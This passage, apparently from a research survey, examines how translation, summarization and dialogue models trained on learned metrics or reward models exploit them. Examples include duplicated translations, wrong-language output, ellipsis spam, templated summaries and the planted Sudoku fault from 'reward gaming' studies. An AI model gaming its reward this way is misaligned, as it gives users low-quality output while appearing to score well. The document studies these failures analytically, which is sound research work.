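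All these comparisons test a whole training procedure against the model it started from, so they show whether training helped but not whether the KL penalty, the word score or the second metric caused the improvement. To isolate the effect of one remedy, raters would have to compare two trained models that differ only in that remedy. Kovacs and colleagues came closest to such a test, though in decoding, by having raters compare ensembles and single metrics on the same candidates.

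## Training metrics to withstand optimization

A developer can change the metric itself instead of combining metrics or constraining the optimizer. The simplest way is to add examples of a known error to the metric's training data and give them low scores.

### Retraining COMET on wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET after finding that MBR decoding with it often chose translations with wrong numbers or names. They started from about 640,000 rated translations from WMT 2017 to 2019. For each translation between German and English that contained a number or a name, they made an altered copy, for instance by adding, deleting or replacing a digit. They gave the copy the original's standardized human rating minus a fixed penalty. They made about 61,000 of these synthetic examples and trained three new versions of COMET, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

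They then measured how much each version's score fell when they altered one detail of a human translation, with 100 samples as pseudo-references:

| Penalty in training | Altered number | Altered name | Altered noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original COMET) | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 |
| 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.279 |
| 0.8 | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.337 |

With the largest penalty, COMET deducted about ten times as much for a wrong number as before. The improvement in decoding was much smaller. These are the F1 scores for numbers and names when the team used the 0.8 version as the utility metric:

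| Translation | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR with original COMET | 90.34 | 89.14 | 65.33 | 54.17 |
| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.65 | 90.17 | 66.48 | 60.48 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 | 67.59 | 62.44 |
| Beam search | 95.91 | 95.73 | 71.55 | 70.03 |

All four scores improved but remained below those of beam search. The German–English number score is better than it looks, because the human reference gets only 93.24 with the same script.

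Retraining hardly changed the metric's agreement with human raters, raising the average system-level correlation over 18 language directions by 0.006. It did no visible harm on ordinary translations, but this standard test of a metric also gave almost no sign that a serious fault had become smaller.

The team tried shares of synthetic data from roughly 10% to 100%, and COMET's sensitivity to numbers and names relative to nouns was best at 10%. They explain that with more synthetic data, the network gets fewer correct translations to contrast with the altered ones.

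Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that XLM-RoBERTa may have learned similar vectors for different numbers during pretraining, which fine-tuning can't easily undo. They cite a study in which pretrained language models were surprisingly bad at filling in the number of legs a bird has. But the tenfold increase in the deduction is some evidence against this explanation, since it shows that the retrained network clearly can distinguish digits. Another possible reason is that each synthetic example differs from its original in a single detail, while sampled candidates differ from one another in many, so better wording can still outweigh a wrong number.

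In the same measurements, the 0.8 version deducted less for untranslated text than the original COMET did. When the team replaced the English translation with a copy of the German source, the original deducted 0.593 and the 0.8 version deducted 0.306, about as much as for replacing one digit. From English into German, the deduction fell from 1.449 to 0.852. The deductions for unrelated sentences stayed almost the same, so this isn't just a change of scale. One possible reason is that a copy has all the right numbers and names. However, the version with the 0.2 penalty deducted more for copies than the original did, so some of the difference may be variation between training runs. Either way, a developer who fixes one fault has to test for the others again.

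### Synthetic failures in xCOMET and MetricX

The original training data for xCOMET and MetricX included artificial failures cruder than a wrong digit. Guerreiro and colleagues added two kinds of hallucination in the later phases of xCOMET's training: oscillatory ones, which repeat themselves, and detached ones, which have lost their connection to the source, though some keep a few of its words. In one example of this partial detachment, a German headline about a comet from outside the solar system becomes "Comet crossed by other star solar system".

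MetricX-23 had used only two types of synthetic example, empty translations and copies of the reference. *MetricX-24* describes a larger set, which includes these:

| Synthetic example | How the developers made it |
|---|---|
| Empty translation | An empty string |
| Fluent but unrelated | Another reference of similar length in the same language |
| Undertranslation | A translation without one of its sentences, or without the last 20–80% of its words |
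| Duplication | The translation twice, with a space in between |
| Copy of the reference | The reference itself, with a perfect score |

The team checked the effect on a synthetic test set it had prepared the same way. A metric can pass such a test by learning how the developers made their examples, so a good result is weak evidence that the metric detects failures they didn't include.

Liu and colleagues' training run with MetricX-24 as the reward was a harder test, and it ended with the model producing mostly wrong-language output. The synthetic examples couldn't have taught the metric much about this failure, because their unrelated sentences are in the right language, while the wrong-language outputs often had roughly the right meaning.

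The small model that learned to write every translation twice is more surprising, because the metric's training data included duplication as a failure. Liu and colleagues believe the metric treated the second copy as a matching reference. If so, two of the synthetic types conflicted, because the examples that copy the reference teach the metric to give a perfect score whenever translation and reference are identical.

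### Updating the reward model during training

A fixed set of synthetic failures also can't cover new errors that the translation model develops during training. Li and colleagues found this problem when translating Chinese–English video subtitles. They trained a reward model on pairs of translations, a "strong" one by GPT-4o and a "weak" one by Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve. The reward model distinguished them with 99.5% accuracy. But during GRPO training, Qwen began to invent content that wasn't in the source, and the reward model scored these translations highly. Its training data included only Qwen translations from before GRPO, which were unlike the new ones.

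Their remedy, RIVAL, treats the reward model $r$ and the translation model $\pi$ as opponents in a game:

$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{strong}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Training $\pi$ raises the score of its translations, and training $r$ lowers that score relative to the strong translator's. Each round has three steps:

1. The current translation model translates the source texts, and the team discards outputs that are already very similar to the strong translations.
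2. The reward model trains on the remaining pairs, with some outputs from earlier rounds mixed in. For a strong translation $y^s$ and a weak one $y^w$, the loss is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^s) - r(x,y^w)\big)$.
3. The team freezes the reward model and trains the translation model on its scores with GRPO.

GPT-4o rated the subtitles from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and style. The table gives the average of the four ratings:

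| System | GPT-4o rating | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, first round | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The first round did worse than plain fine-tuning, but the second did better, which supports updating the reward model. In the third round, the CometKiwi score rose slightly while GPT-4o's rating fell, so even a freshly trained reward model didn't keep the translations improving.

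Li and colleagues suggest that a reward based only on preferences constrains the translation model too little. For news and other WMT texts, they therefore added a second output to the reward model that predicts the BLEU score. In English-to-Chinese translation without this output, CometKiwi rose from 69.64 after the first round to 71.91 after the third, but BLEU fell from 33.34 to 30.14. With it, both scores rose over the same rounds, CometKiwi from 69.12 to 72.60 and BLEU from 34.76 to 39.39. Fine-tuning on the strong translations, a much simpler method, reached 71.39 and 38.77, so the final advantage over it was small.

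The evidence on subtitles is weaker than it appears from the ratings, because GPT-4o wrote the strong translations and also rated all the systems, using its own translations as the reference. RIVAL trains a model to produce text that a reward model can't distinguish from GPT-4o's, so part of the higher rating may reflect a similar style. Three human annotators also rated translations, and Li and colleagues report that the annotators' average scores were close to GPT-4o's. This agreement supports using GPT-4o as a judge in general, but it doesn't provide a separate human comparison of the rounds.

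The method also depends on the strong translator being better than the translation model. Once the translation model is nearly as good, it will translate many sentences better than the strong translator does, and the reward model will learn the wrong preference from those pairs. If the two translators produced the same distribution of translations, the difference in the formula would be zero for every $r$, and neither the reward model nor the translation model could learn anything more from the game.

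### Ranking candidates together

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, trace the weakness to reward models scoring translations one at a time. GRPO uses only the differences in score within a group of outputs, and a model that scores each translation alone may miss an error that comparison with a better translation would reveal.

In one of their examples, a Chinese notice offers a discount written literally as "seven-five", meaning customers pay 75% of the price. One candidate translation reads "75% off" and another "25% off". DeepSeek-R1 gave both 10 out of 10 when it scored them separately. When it scored them together, it gave the incorrect "75% off" 1 and the correct "25% off" 10.

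Their own reward model, GRRM, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that takes the source and up to four translations at once. It writes a comparison, ranks the translations and then gives each a score. The team trained it on about 18,800 Chinese–English examples for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had ranked the candidates. They first fine-tuned it on Gemini's comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to increase the share of pairs that it orders correctly:

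$$R_{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{\binom{G}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sgn}(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) = \operatorname{sgn}(q_i - q_j)\big]$$

Here $G$ is the number of candidates, $\hat r_i$ is GRRM's score for candidate $i$, and $q_i$ is Gemini's. A tie counts as correct only if Gemini's scores are also tied. Another term rewards getting the size of the differences right.

For comparison, the team trained two models that score each translation separately. The "pair-trained scorer" learned from pairs, like RIVAL's reward model, and returns only a number. The "written scorer" writes an analysis before its score. The table shows the share of pairs that each model ordered correctly. The first column of results gives the average over five sets with human ratings. The second covers a set of idioms, slang and technical terms, where the model has to rank an expert's translation above a machine's.

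| Model | Candidates scored | Human-rated sets | Difficult set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XXL | Separately | 62.8% | 46.7% |
| Pair-trained scorer | Separately | 62.8% | 58.8% |
| Written scorer | Separately | 50.6% | 38.4% |
| GRRM | Together | 62.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Separately | 57.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Together | 66.4% | 88.9% |

Gemini clearly did better when it scored the candidates together. GRRM's advantage over CometKiwi, however, comes entirely from the difficult set, and GRRM did slightly worse on the human-rated sets.

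### Are separate scores easier to exploit?

Yang and colleagues then used each model as the reward in GRPO. The translation model wrote out its reasoning before translating, and another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the results against human references. The last two columns average seven European target languages:

| Reward | English–Chinese, BLEURT | English–Chinese, judge | Other languages, BLEURT | Other languages, judge |
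|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.99 | 76.80 | 57.14 | 65.71 |
| BLEURT | 67.09 | 85.52 | 66.55 | 82.00 |
| CometKiwi | 65.28 | 84.50 | 61.44 | 75.40 |
| Pair-trained scorer | 60.20 | 76.99 | 56.53 | 64.93 |
| Written scorer | 44.28 | 45.54 | 27.53 | 8.15 |
| GRRM | 64.80 | 87.91 | 64.65 | 83.86 |

The models trained with the pair-trained and written scorers tended to answer in English when the target was another language. Training with GRRM didn't cause this, although GRRM's training data was also only in Chinese and English. The team concludes that ordinary scoring models are easier to exploit.

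The results support a narrower conclusion, because CometKiwi also scores each translation separately and without a reference, yet it improved the translations substantially. The starting model seems to matter too. With a translation model that didn't write out its reasoning, the pair-trained scorer raised the judge's score for the seven languages from 75.33 to 78.21, close to GRRM's 78.88. Only the written scorer failed with both models. The non-reasoning model had learned from translations in many languages before GRPO, while the reasoning model had learned only from Chinese and English and was probably more prone to answer in the wrong language.

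Yang and colleagues also point out that the written scorer's rewards came close to their maximum early in training, while GRRM's didn't. This is weak evidence that GRRM is robust, because its scores are relative to the group, so a model can't easily raise all of them at once.

Joint scoring may worsen one weakness of GRPO, its tendency to turn tiny differences into strong training signals. For a sentence about women's "political status" in Afghanistan, Gemini gave three translations 10 points each when it scored them separately. When it scored them together, it gave 10 to "status", 9 to "role" and 8 to "clout". "Clout" is arguably too informal, but consistently scoring "status" above "role" would push the model being trained toward one wording with little gain in quality.

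No human raters judged the trained models. On the difficult set, the team compared its best model with Seed-X, another 7-billion-parameter translation model trained by reinforcement learning, and the automatic evaluations disagreed. BLEURT and MetricX-24 scored Seed-X higher in both translation directions, while GPT-5.6-Luna preferred the GRRM-trained model's translation in 56% of cases and Seed-X's in 40%. The LLM judges may be right, since they identified wrong numbers and reversed meanings that BLEURT had missed. But GRRM learned from Gemini's judgments, and other LLM judges may share some of Gemini's preferences.

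### The cost of new ratings and the next search

Training a metric on human ratings of optimized output could help it detect errors that nobody had thought to synthesize, but it would require many ratings. Li and colleagues trained their subtitle reward model on 60,000 samples, while Kovacs and colleagues' large human evaluation covered 400 source segments per language pair. The ratings would also become outdated as training changed the translations. RIVAL and GRRM avoid the expense by relying on GPT-4o and Gemini, but the reward model probably misses the same errors that those models do.

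A new search against a repaired metric can also exploit another weakness. For example, when Liu and colleagues blocked output in the wrong language, they got translations with added material instead.

Yang and colleagues ran a mild test of this kind, using GRRM to choose the best of four translations from a model they had already trained on GRRM. The judge's average score rose from 87.60 to 88.25, compared with a rise from 77.36 to 82.47 for the model before GRPO. The second round of optimization did no visible harm but added little. The test is mild because four candidates would seldom include a rare output whose GRRM score is far too high.

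## Summarization and dialogue models trained on automatic rewards

A single human reference is a weaker guide to quality in summarization and dialogue than in translation. A good translation has to convey everything in its source, which leaves a model fairly little freedom. A summary has to leave things out, and two good summaries of an article may have few facts in common. Good replies in a conversation vary even more, and they needn't resemble the one that somebody actually gave.

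The references in the standard datasets are also poor. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with the news sites' bullet-point highlights. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had people rate these highlights and the first three sentences of each article from 1 to 7. The highlights averaged 5.54, and the opening sentences averaged 6.23, or 5.68 after correcting for their greater length. The team then reread 20 cases in which the highlights were rated much lower than the opening sentences. In 13 cases the highlights omitted a key point, and in 10 they contained information that wasn't in the article.

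XSum, another dataset, uses the first sentence of each BBC article as the summary of the rest, but the rest of the article often doesn't repeat the facts in that sentence. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, had three people check each of 100 XSum reference summaries. The article supported the whole summary in only 23.6% of their judgments.

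Many automatic rewards for summarization measure only one property, such as word overlap or consistency with the source. Training on such a reward can improve that property while making others worse.

### Training on ROUGE

ROUGE is the usual lexical metric for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

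Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L as a reward on CNN/Daily Mail. For each article, the model wrote one summary $y^s$ by sampling and another, $\hat y$, by greedy decoding. With $r$ as the reward, training minimized

$$L_{\text{RL}} = \big(r(\hat y) - r(y^s)\big)\,\log p_\theta(y^s \mid x)$$

so a sampled summary became more probable if it beat the greedy one. A second version added the ordinary likelihood loss on the human summary. Five readers per summary then rated the results for 100 articles from 1 to 10:

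| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone produced the highest ROUGE scores and by far the least readable summaries. One summary, about a motor race, starts well but ends in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Its ROUGE-1 score was 50, while the mixed version's summary scored 44. ROUGE-L gives credit for any matching word in the right order, so stray words like "the" and "in" have a good chance of raising the score. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

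The mixed objective fixed the readability problem, and readers rated its output slightly above that of likelihood training, but they didn't rate accuracy. In the same example, the mixed version describes the driver Jenson Button as somebody's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which garbles a statistic about two other drivers. A reader who hasn't seen the article would notice the fragments but might well believe this sentence.

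*Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only model's scores out of its comparison because of the readability problem.

### ROUGE and a learned reward under increasing pressure

Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on human choices to predict which of two summaries of the same Reddit post a person would prefer, using the same pairwise loss as RIVAL's reward model. They then trained summarizers on its scores using PPO with a KL penalty. At this level of optimization, the summaries also improved in people's judgment. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer's output to the human reference 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times the size.

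The team trained a series of summarizers on an earlier version of the reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, to find out when further optimization would stop improving the summaries. As the penalty weakened, people's preference for the summaries first rose and then fell, while the reward model kept predicting better results. Eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

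One heavily overoptimized model summarized a man's wish to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by complaints and "pls". Its summaries of other posts followed almost the same template, down to the misspellings. Unlike the hotel review that BLEURT rewarded, each summary still gave the rough gist of its own post, so counting identical outputs would not have exposed the problem.

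In a second experiment, which involved no training, the team sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from a supervised model and kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models. As the number of samples grew, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level, even though ROUGE had the advantage of using the human reference, which the reward models never see.

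The two experiments cover very different ranges. Choosing the best of $n$ samples produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original model is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

or 6.6 for 2,048 samples. The model that wrote about gymnastics had a KL divergence of 250, which a search could match only with about $e^{251}$ samples. But the team also found that at the same average reward, PPO and best-of-$n$ summaries were about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the original model. The divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimization pressure between the two methods.

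The team also measured how often each metric agreed with people about two summaries from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model:

| Agreement with a labeler | Supervised model | Model trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |

After training, ROUGE agreed with human judgments of the summaries no more often than chance. The reward model's agreement with people also fell, but by less than people's agreement with each other did, so the summaries may simply have become harder to tell apart.

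The reward model was clearly biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it longer, the reward model scored the new version higher about as often as people preferred it (89.2% versus 88.6%). When they improved it by making it shorter, the reward model scored the new version higher in 66.0% of cases, while people preferred it in 76.2%. The trained summarizers produced longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered people's preference for them by about 5 percentage points. The reward model also had some trouble with duplication, scoring a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time.

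Stiennon and colleagues had people judge optimized output, which developers of translation metrics can rarely do. The final reward model's training data included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from models trained on the previous version of the reward model. Collecting the judgments was expensive, since the whole training set took thousands of hours of labelers' time.

### Rewarding similar meaning

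Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, replaced ROUGE with BERTScore, which can give credit for a synonym. These are their results on CNN/Daily Mail, where the last column shows the share of five-word sequences that were repeats:

| Training | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 62.77 | 29.46 | – |
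| ROUGE-L reward only | 60.11 | 33.89 | – |
| ROUGE-L reward + likelihood | 61.38 | 33.07 | 66.8% |
| BERTScore reward only | 66.93 | 30.96 | 22.0% |
| BERTScore reward + likelihood | 66.64 | 31.28 | 26.0% |

Training on ROUGE lowered BERTScore, while training on BERTScore gave a slightly higher ROUGE-L than likelihood training did. Human judges compared summaries for 500 randomly chosen items. They found those from the model trained on BERTScore more fluent than those from the model trained on ROUGE-L with likelihood in 54.0% of cases and less fluent in 31.7%. They found them more relevant in 48.7% of cases and less relevant in 38.5%.

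The baseline was weak. Two thirds of its five-word sequences were repeats, partly because the team left out Paulus and colleagues' rule that stops the model from writing the same three-word sequence twice. Some of the preference for BERTScore may therefore reflect repetition that developers can easily fix. The judges also didn't compare either system with plain likelihood training, so their ratings don't show that the BERTScore reward improved on the starting model.

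Still, the model trained on the BERTScore reward produced readable text without a likelihood loss, which supports Gehrmann's view that metrics of meaning are harder to exploit than ROUGE. The reward also introduced faults, such as changing "takes victory" to "wins victory" in a headline about a cycling race, presumably because the two verbs have similar vectors.

### Rewarding factual consistency

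Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore checks a summary against the article. A natural language inference classifier can, because it estimates whether one text entails another, that is, whether the second must be true if the first is.

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used such a classifier as a reward but compared the summary with the human reference. Checking it against the full article had worked less well, probably because the classifier had learned from short texts. Let $E$ be the average probability that the reference entails a sentence of the summary. The reward was

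$$E \times \frac{\text{tokens in the summary}}{\text{tokens in the reference}}$$

The second factor is meant to offset the misleadingly high entailment scores that very short sentences can get, but it also creates an incentive to write long summaries. A summary as long as the reference with $E = 0.9$ gets a reward of 0.9, while one twice as long with $E = 0.5$ gets 1.0. The likelihood loss, which the team kept in training, may have limited this effect.

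The entailment reward raised the average entailment score from 27.2% to 29.0%, and a ROUGE reward raised it from the same starting point to 28.2%, so the benefit specific to the entailment reward was small. Pasunuru and Bansal got their best overall results by alternating between training batches that used the entailment reward and batches that used a version of ROUGE that gives important words more weight. For 100 articles, people found this model's summaries more relevant than an earlier system's in 55 cases and less relevant in 34. That comparison can't separate the effect of the entailment reward from the effects of the other changes.

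Roit and colleagues had a stronger classifier and could check summaries against the article. They fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model, on XSum and then trained it by reinforcement learning. The reward was the log-probability that the article entails the summary, combined with a KL penalty. They trained two versions, one with twice the KL penalty and a lower sampling temperature. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per system, and they had to answer no for even a slight deviation.

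| Training | Entailed, by the classifier | Supported, by raters | Covers the important points, by raters | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 45.3 |
| Supervised, on entailed references only | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 43.8 |
| Entailment reward, heavier penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 44.8 |
| Entailment reward, lighter penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 41.8 |

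With the lighter penalty, the classifier's score rose by 31 points and the raters' by 29, so the raters confirmed almost the whole gain. This is one of the best results for an automatic reward among the human evaluations discussed so far. ROUGE fell, but that is weak evidence against the summaries, because XSum's references contain unsupported facts and a model that guesses them gets a higher ROUGE score.

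The classifier accepted far too many summaries both before and after training. At the end of training, it accepted 94.7% of them while the raters accepted 56.6%, so at least 38% had errors that it missed. More training on the same reward could do little to reduce those errors and might make them more common.

Developers could instead use a language model as the judge. Gehrmann had several language models judge whether 7,793 summaries were attributable to their articles. Their correlations with human judgments were between 0.42 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a dedicated metric trained on similar human ratings. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time. The judges' accuracies ranged from 70% to 74%, so two of them would agree only about 60% of the time if their errors were independent. Some of the apparent shared errors must be mistakes in the human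 labels, since the raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Even so, one of these two models would be a poor check on a summarizer trained with the other.

Gehrmann also describes the growing use of rubrics, where a reward model scores a list of specific criteria instead of giving one general preference. A rubric could reward consistency, coverage and brevity together, but each score would still depend on a judge that makes errors like these.

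### Copying more or saying less

A summarizer can become more consistent with the article without getting better at summarizing, either by copying sentences from it, which are rarely wrong, or by making fewer claims. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a metric of factual consistency, found that factual errors become more frequent as the wording of summaries moves further from the source.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) argue in *Faithful or Extractive?* that a fair test compares a summarization system with a control that copies just as much from the source. The methods they tested for improving faithfulness didn't consistently beat this control. They also trained a selector to choose summaries that were both faithful and original. In human evaluations on two datasets, its choices were more faithful than the baseline's and copied less.

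With the lighter penalty, Roit and colleagues' model did copy more (75.0% of summary words also occurred in the article, up from 68.9%) and write shorter summaries (17.7 tokens on average, down from 21.7). Neither change seems large enough to explain the improvement. If every token had the same independent chance of introducing an unsupported claim, shorter summaries alone would have raised the raters' figure from 27% to about 35%, well short of 57%. The raters also found that the shorter summaries covered the important points more often.

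Copying is harder to rule out. The copied passages averaged about one word, so the model wasn't lifting whole sentences. Among smaller models, Roit and colleagues compared theirs with FactPegasus, an earlier system designed for factual consistency, which copied slightly more. Their model scored 46.7 on Q², a consistency metric that wasn't the reward, and FactPegasus scored 42.7. Ladhak and colleagues ask for this kind of comparison, but this one uses an automatic metric and two systems that differ in many other ways.

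The choice of reward also affects summary length. On Reddit posts, summaries averaged 26.6 tokens from the model trained with the entailment reward, 27.7 from the supervised model, and 37.1 from Stiennon and colleagues' preference-trained model. The classifier accepted 99.4% of the entailment-reward model's summaries and 94.6% of the preference-trained model's, but longer summaries contain more claims to check and may also be more informative.

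Human preferences can also encourage copying. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which labelers preferred copied text and the model became highly extractive. Their own training had no consistent effect on copying. Overlap with the post rose from 49.0% to 53.3% for the smaller model and fell from 48.9% to 46.0% for the larger one.

### Controlled cases of reward gaming

In real summaries, it is hard to prove which feature a model has exploited. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, therefore built cases in which they knew the fault in advance. They use "reward gaming" for training in which a model converges to high rewards while producing low-quality text with some undesirable pattern. They distinguish three causes:

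- Annotators systematically mislabel a group of examples.
- The rated data contains an accidental correlation, for instance if every translation that mentions the United Nations happens to be good.
- The rated data doesn't cover some kinds of text, so the reward for them is arbitrary.

Their test task was Sudoku, written out as a sequence of digits. The model has to complete a valid grid from its first 36 to 80 cells, and a program can check every answer. For the first cause, the team trained a classifier on 500,000 valid and 500,000 invalid grids, but labeled 500 invalid ones as valid. Those 500 were the only grids that ended in 7.

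The classifier labeled 99.3% of held-out grids correctly but misclassified every one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7. With this classifier as the reward, the average reward rose above 0.8 and about 85% of the model's answers ended in 7, but fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained by ordinary likelihood on the positive examples, including the 500 mislabeled ones, completed 74.7% of grids correctly.

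The second experiment had no labeling errors. In this data, 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a digit among their last nine digits, and the resulting classifier was 99.9% accurate. The model soon learned to avoid these repeats. Early in training, 92.8% of its answers without a repeat were still invalid, but these invalid answers received an average reward of 0.983, while valid answers received 0.999. Avoiding repeats therefore earned nearly the full reward, which left the model little incentive to solve the puzzle.

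The tasks are artificial, with very small networks and one planted fault each, so they don't show how often reward gaming happens in practice. The team also chose the KL penalty weight that gave the highest reward on validation data, which favors a penalty too weak to prevent gaming. The results do show that training can make a pattern dominant even when the mislabeled examples behind it make up only 0.05% of the rated data.

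Pang and colleagues also found a natural case in Chinese-to-English translation. Their reward model, trained on MQM error spans to score individual words, gave an ellipsis a score close to 1 in almost any context. By the end of the translation model's training, more than three quarters of its sampled translations contained an ellipsis.

### Dialogue

For the third cause, text that the rated data doesn't cover, Pang and colleagues cite an agent from earlier work that learned to negotiate in incomprehensible sentences. ADEM, an early learned metric for dialogue, had the same weakness. It turns the conversation so far, a reference reply and the model's reply into vectors $c$, $r$ and $\hat r$, and computes

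$$\text{score} = \frac{c^\top M \hat r + r^\top N \hat r - \alpha}{\beta}$$

*Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) explains that training fits the matrices $M$ and $N$ to human ratings by minimizing squared error. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the scale.

*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), which introduced ADEM, tested how well the metric scores a dialogue system whose replies were excluded from its training data. When the Dual Encoder was excluded, ADEM's rank correlation with human scores was still 0.36 on the full test set, but it was 0.03 on the Dual Encoder's own replies. Training a dialogue model with reinforcement learning in effect creates a new system, so ADEM's scores could become meaningless as the model trains.

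*Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019) searched for the replies with the highest ADEM scores and had people rate them from 1 to 5. The average rating over 250 samples was 1.9. The researchers had also planned to have people rank ADEM's top five replies, but most were so bad that the annotators had no preference. Simple changes that ruined a reply often left its score high.

The formula helps explain why. For a given conversation and reference, ADEM's score is linear in the reply's vector $\hat r$, so it keeps rising as that vector extends in one direction. The formula has no penalty for going too far in that direction. The researchers suggest that a nonlinear scoring model would suit the task better.

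*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) took its rewards from recorded conversations between people and dialogue models. The model learned only from these recordings, so if it overestimated the reward for a reply unlike any in them, no new feedback could correct it. Stiennon and colleagues credit this work as the precedent for their KL penalty, which keeps a model's output near the text that people have rated.

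Jaques and colleagues added a second safeguard. At each step, the model estimates the future reward of about 20,000 possible next words, and the highest estimate tends to be too high, a problem called the optimizer's curse. They therefore replaced each estimate with a lower bound, which reduces uncertain estimates more. In live conversations with people, the method did significantly better than earlier ways of learning from a fixed set of data.

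## Comparison with reward models in RLHF

Stiennon and colleagues' summarizers were an early use of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers now apply to general-purpose chatbots. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers, then train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of the language model's answers, and finally optimize the language model for the reward model's score.

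If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the second stage assumes that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which gives the same pairwise loss as in RIVAL.

### Preferences and ratings

| | Reward model | Learned metric |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A prompt and an answer | A translation with its source, a human reference or both |
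| Training data | Choices between two answers to one prompt | Ratings of single translations |
| Usual test | How often it picks the preferred answer | Agreement with raters on segments and systems |
| Retraining | Sometimes during a training run, on the model's new answers | With each new release, on further WMT ratings |

The difference in training data matters for optimization. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, so learning which prompts are hard doesn't reduce a reward model's loss. Learning which sentences are hard does reduce COMET's loss, because COMET is trained to predict the ratings themselves and hard sentences tend to get lower ones. But recognizing a hard sentence doesn't help in choosing among its translations. Preference training is better suited to optimization in this respect, but the resulting score has no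 absolute meaning, so a developer can't use it to judge whether the best of four answers is any good.

Both kinds of test use text that nobody has optimized against the model being tested. Gehrmann cites work in which a reward model's benchmark score correlated poorly with the quality of the systems trained with that model. He also objects that reward-model benchmarks do not measure calibration, meaning whether a larger difference in score reflects a larger difference in quality.

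### Two fields with little contact

Gehrmann argues more broadly that research on metrics and research on reward models have developed separately and repeated the same mistakes. For each year from 2021 to 2025, he collected up to 300 papers per field and examined their citations. Fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to the other. This figure is approximate because he identified the fields by words such as "metric" and "reward" in titles and abstracts.

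He also tried a metric on a reward-model benchmark, RewardBench-M, which asks which of two translations people rated higher. Its developers had concluded that the hard pairs called for more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tested any translation metric. Gehrmann ran the 2022 version of CometKiwi, which has 550 million parameters, against the two language models that had done best:

| Model | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
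|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

CometKiwi did best on translations into Chinese and almost matched the best model on translations into German, although it is far smaller. It was only 9 points better than guessing on translations into English. These results are a good reason to include metrics in such benchmarks, but not to prefer them in general.

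Gehrmann argues against merging the two fields because, if everyone developed their models on the same few benchmarks, those benchmarks would become targets too.

### How true quality rises and falls

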